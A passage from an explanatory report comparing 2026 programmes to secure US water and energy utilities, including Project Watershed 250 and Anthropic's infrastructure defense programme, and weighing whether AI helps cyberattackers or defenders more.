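| Project Watershed 250, 31 August | White House and Texas Cyber Command, with 13 companies | Assessments, repairs and defensive tools | Texas utilities, for six months |
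| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, 8 October | Anthropic and 11 partners | AI models, on-site engineers and threat research | Companies and teams that protect industrial systems |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, 20 October | Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation | Software, hardware, installation and training | Up to 500 utilities, $10 million |

Sabin (2026), in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, names the companies in the Texas project but gives no budget. The official announcement did not include the number of utilities taking part, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*. Most reports give the project's length as six months, but National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called it a 60-day pilot in MeriTalk's *ONCD Plans to Expand Project Watershed 250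 to Other Sectors*. He plans to extend whatever works to other industries.

Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that any American water, electricity or gas utility with under $100 million in annual revenue can apply to the foundation, which the founders say covers 97 per cent of them. If 500 take part, the $10 million comes to $20,000 each, less than a year's pay for one security specialist. Stupak puts the number of water districts alone at about 100,000, so those 500 would include at most one in 200 of them.

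According to Johnson (2026), Anthropic's programme to secure critical infrastructure pairs its models and engineers with established security companies. The programme is therefore likely to reach a small town only through a supplier. Anthropic (2026) says its earlier project with large technology companies found many vulnerabilities but has not yet reduced the risk enough.

None of the four is known to have published results. The best evidence about what helps comes from a year-long Department of Agriculture trial that ended in 2025. Its advisers completed 24 full assessments and made nearly 300 contacts with rural utilities. The utilities were most willing to engage when someone came in person and spoke plainly. FDD reports that Congress is considering a permanent team of such advisers. Free software may do little for a utility whose only technician has no time to install it, and someone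 has to maintain it after the pilot ends.

The new help may also replace money that utilities are losing. In August a guest on PBS warned that federal grants for state and local cybersecurity would lapse that autumn unless the Senate renewed them (Landers, 2026, *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*). The American Water Works Association asked Congress the same week for continued investment (AWWA, 2026).

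### Will AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI may favour attackers, partly because it reduces the time and money needed to learn how to attack an industrial system. These systems are often so unusual that learning to attack one was a poor use of a hacker's time. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says that this no longer matters when the work takes "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. Attackers can also use AI to carry out many more attacks that need no new technique, such as those on default passwords and exposed equipment. They can use a new model on the day they get it, while a utility may need months to arrange a shutdown and install one update.

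Defenders keep some advantages even when attackers get better models. They have the plant's drawings and control programs, which an attacker has to steal, and they can test their systems without hiding. Early access to closed models also gives some of them several months to find weaknesses before attackers have an equally good open-weight model. Wieczorek thinks AI will also make it affordable to build protection for equipment that exists in only a dozen units. National laboratories are using AI to model the grid, and one new model did calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026).

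Wieczorek's figure of "$3 and three minutes" is hard to reconcile with Forescout's experiment, in which the last stage alone cost $535.74 even with an expert's help. The defenders' case is also incomplete. Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to figures relayed by Infobae, but a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone repairs it. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of industrial systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

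Booz Allen expects attackers to keep their advantage for now and defenders to start regaining it within one to two years. That may be right for a company like Duke Energy, which has security staff and access to Mythos. It is much less likely for a town with two technicians, which has too few people to make the repairs. Removing an unneeded internet connection this month would probably help such a town more than getting access to a better model next year.

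Most of the people quoted on both sides sell security services, and their forecasts tend to support buying more of those services. They agree, however, that while AI can propose a change to a running plant in seconds, an engineer who is accountable for the result still has to decide whether the change is safe to make.
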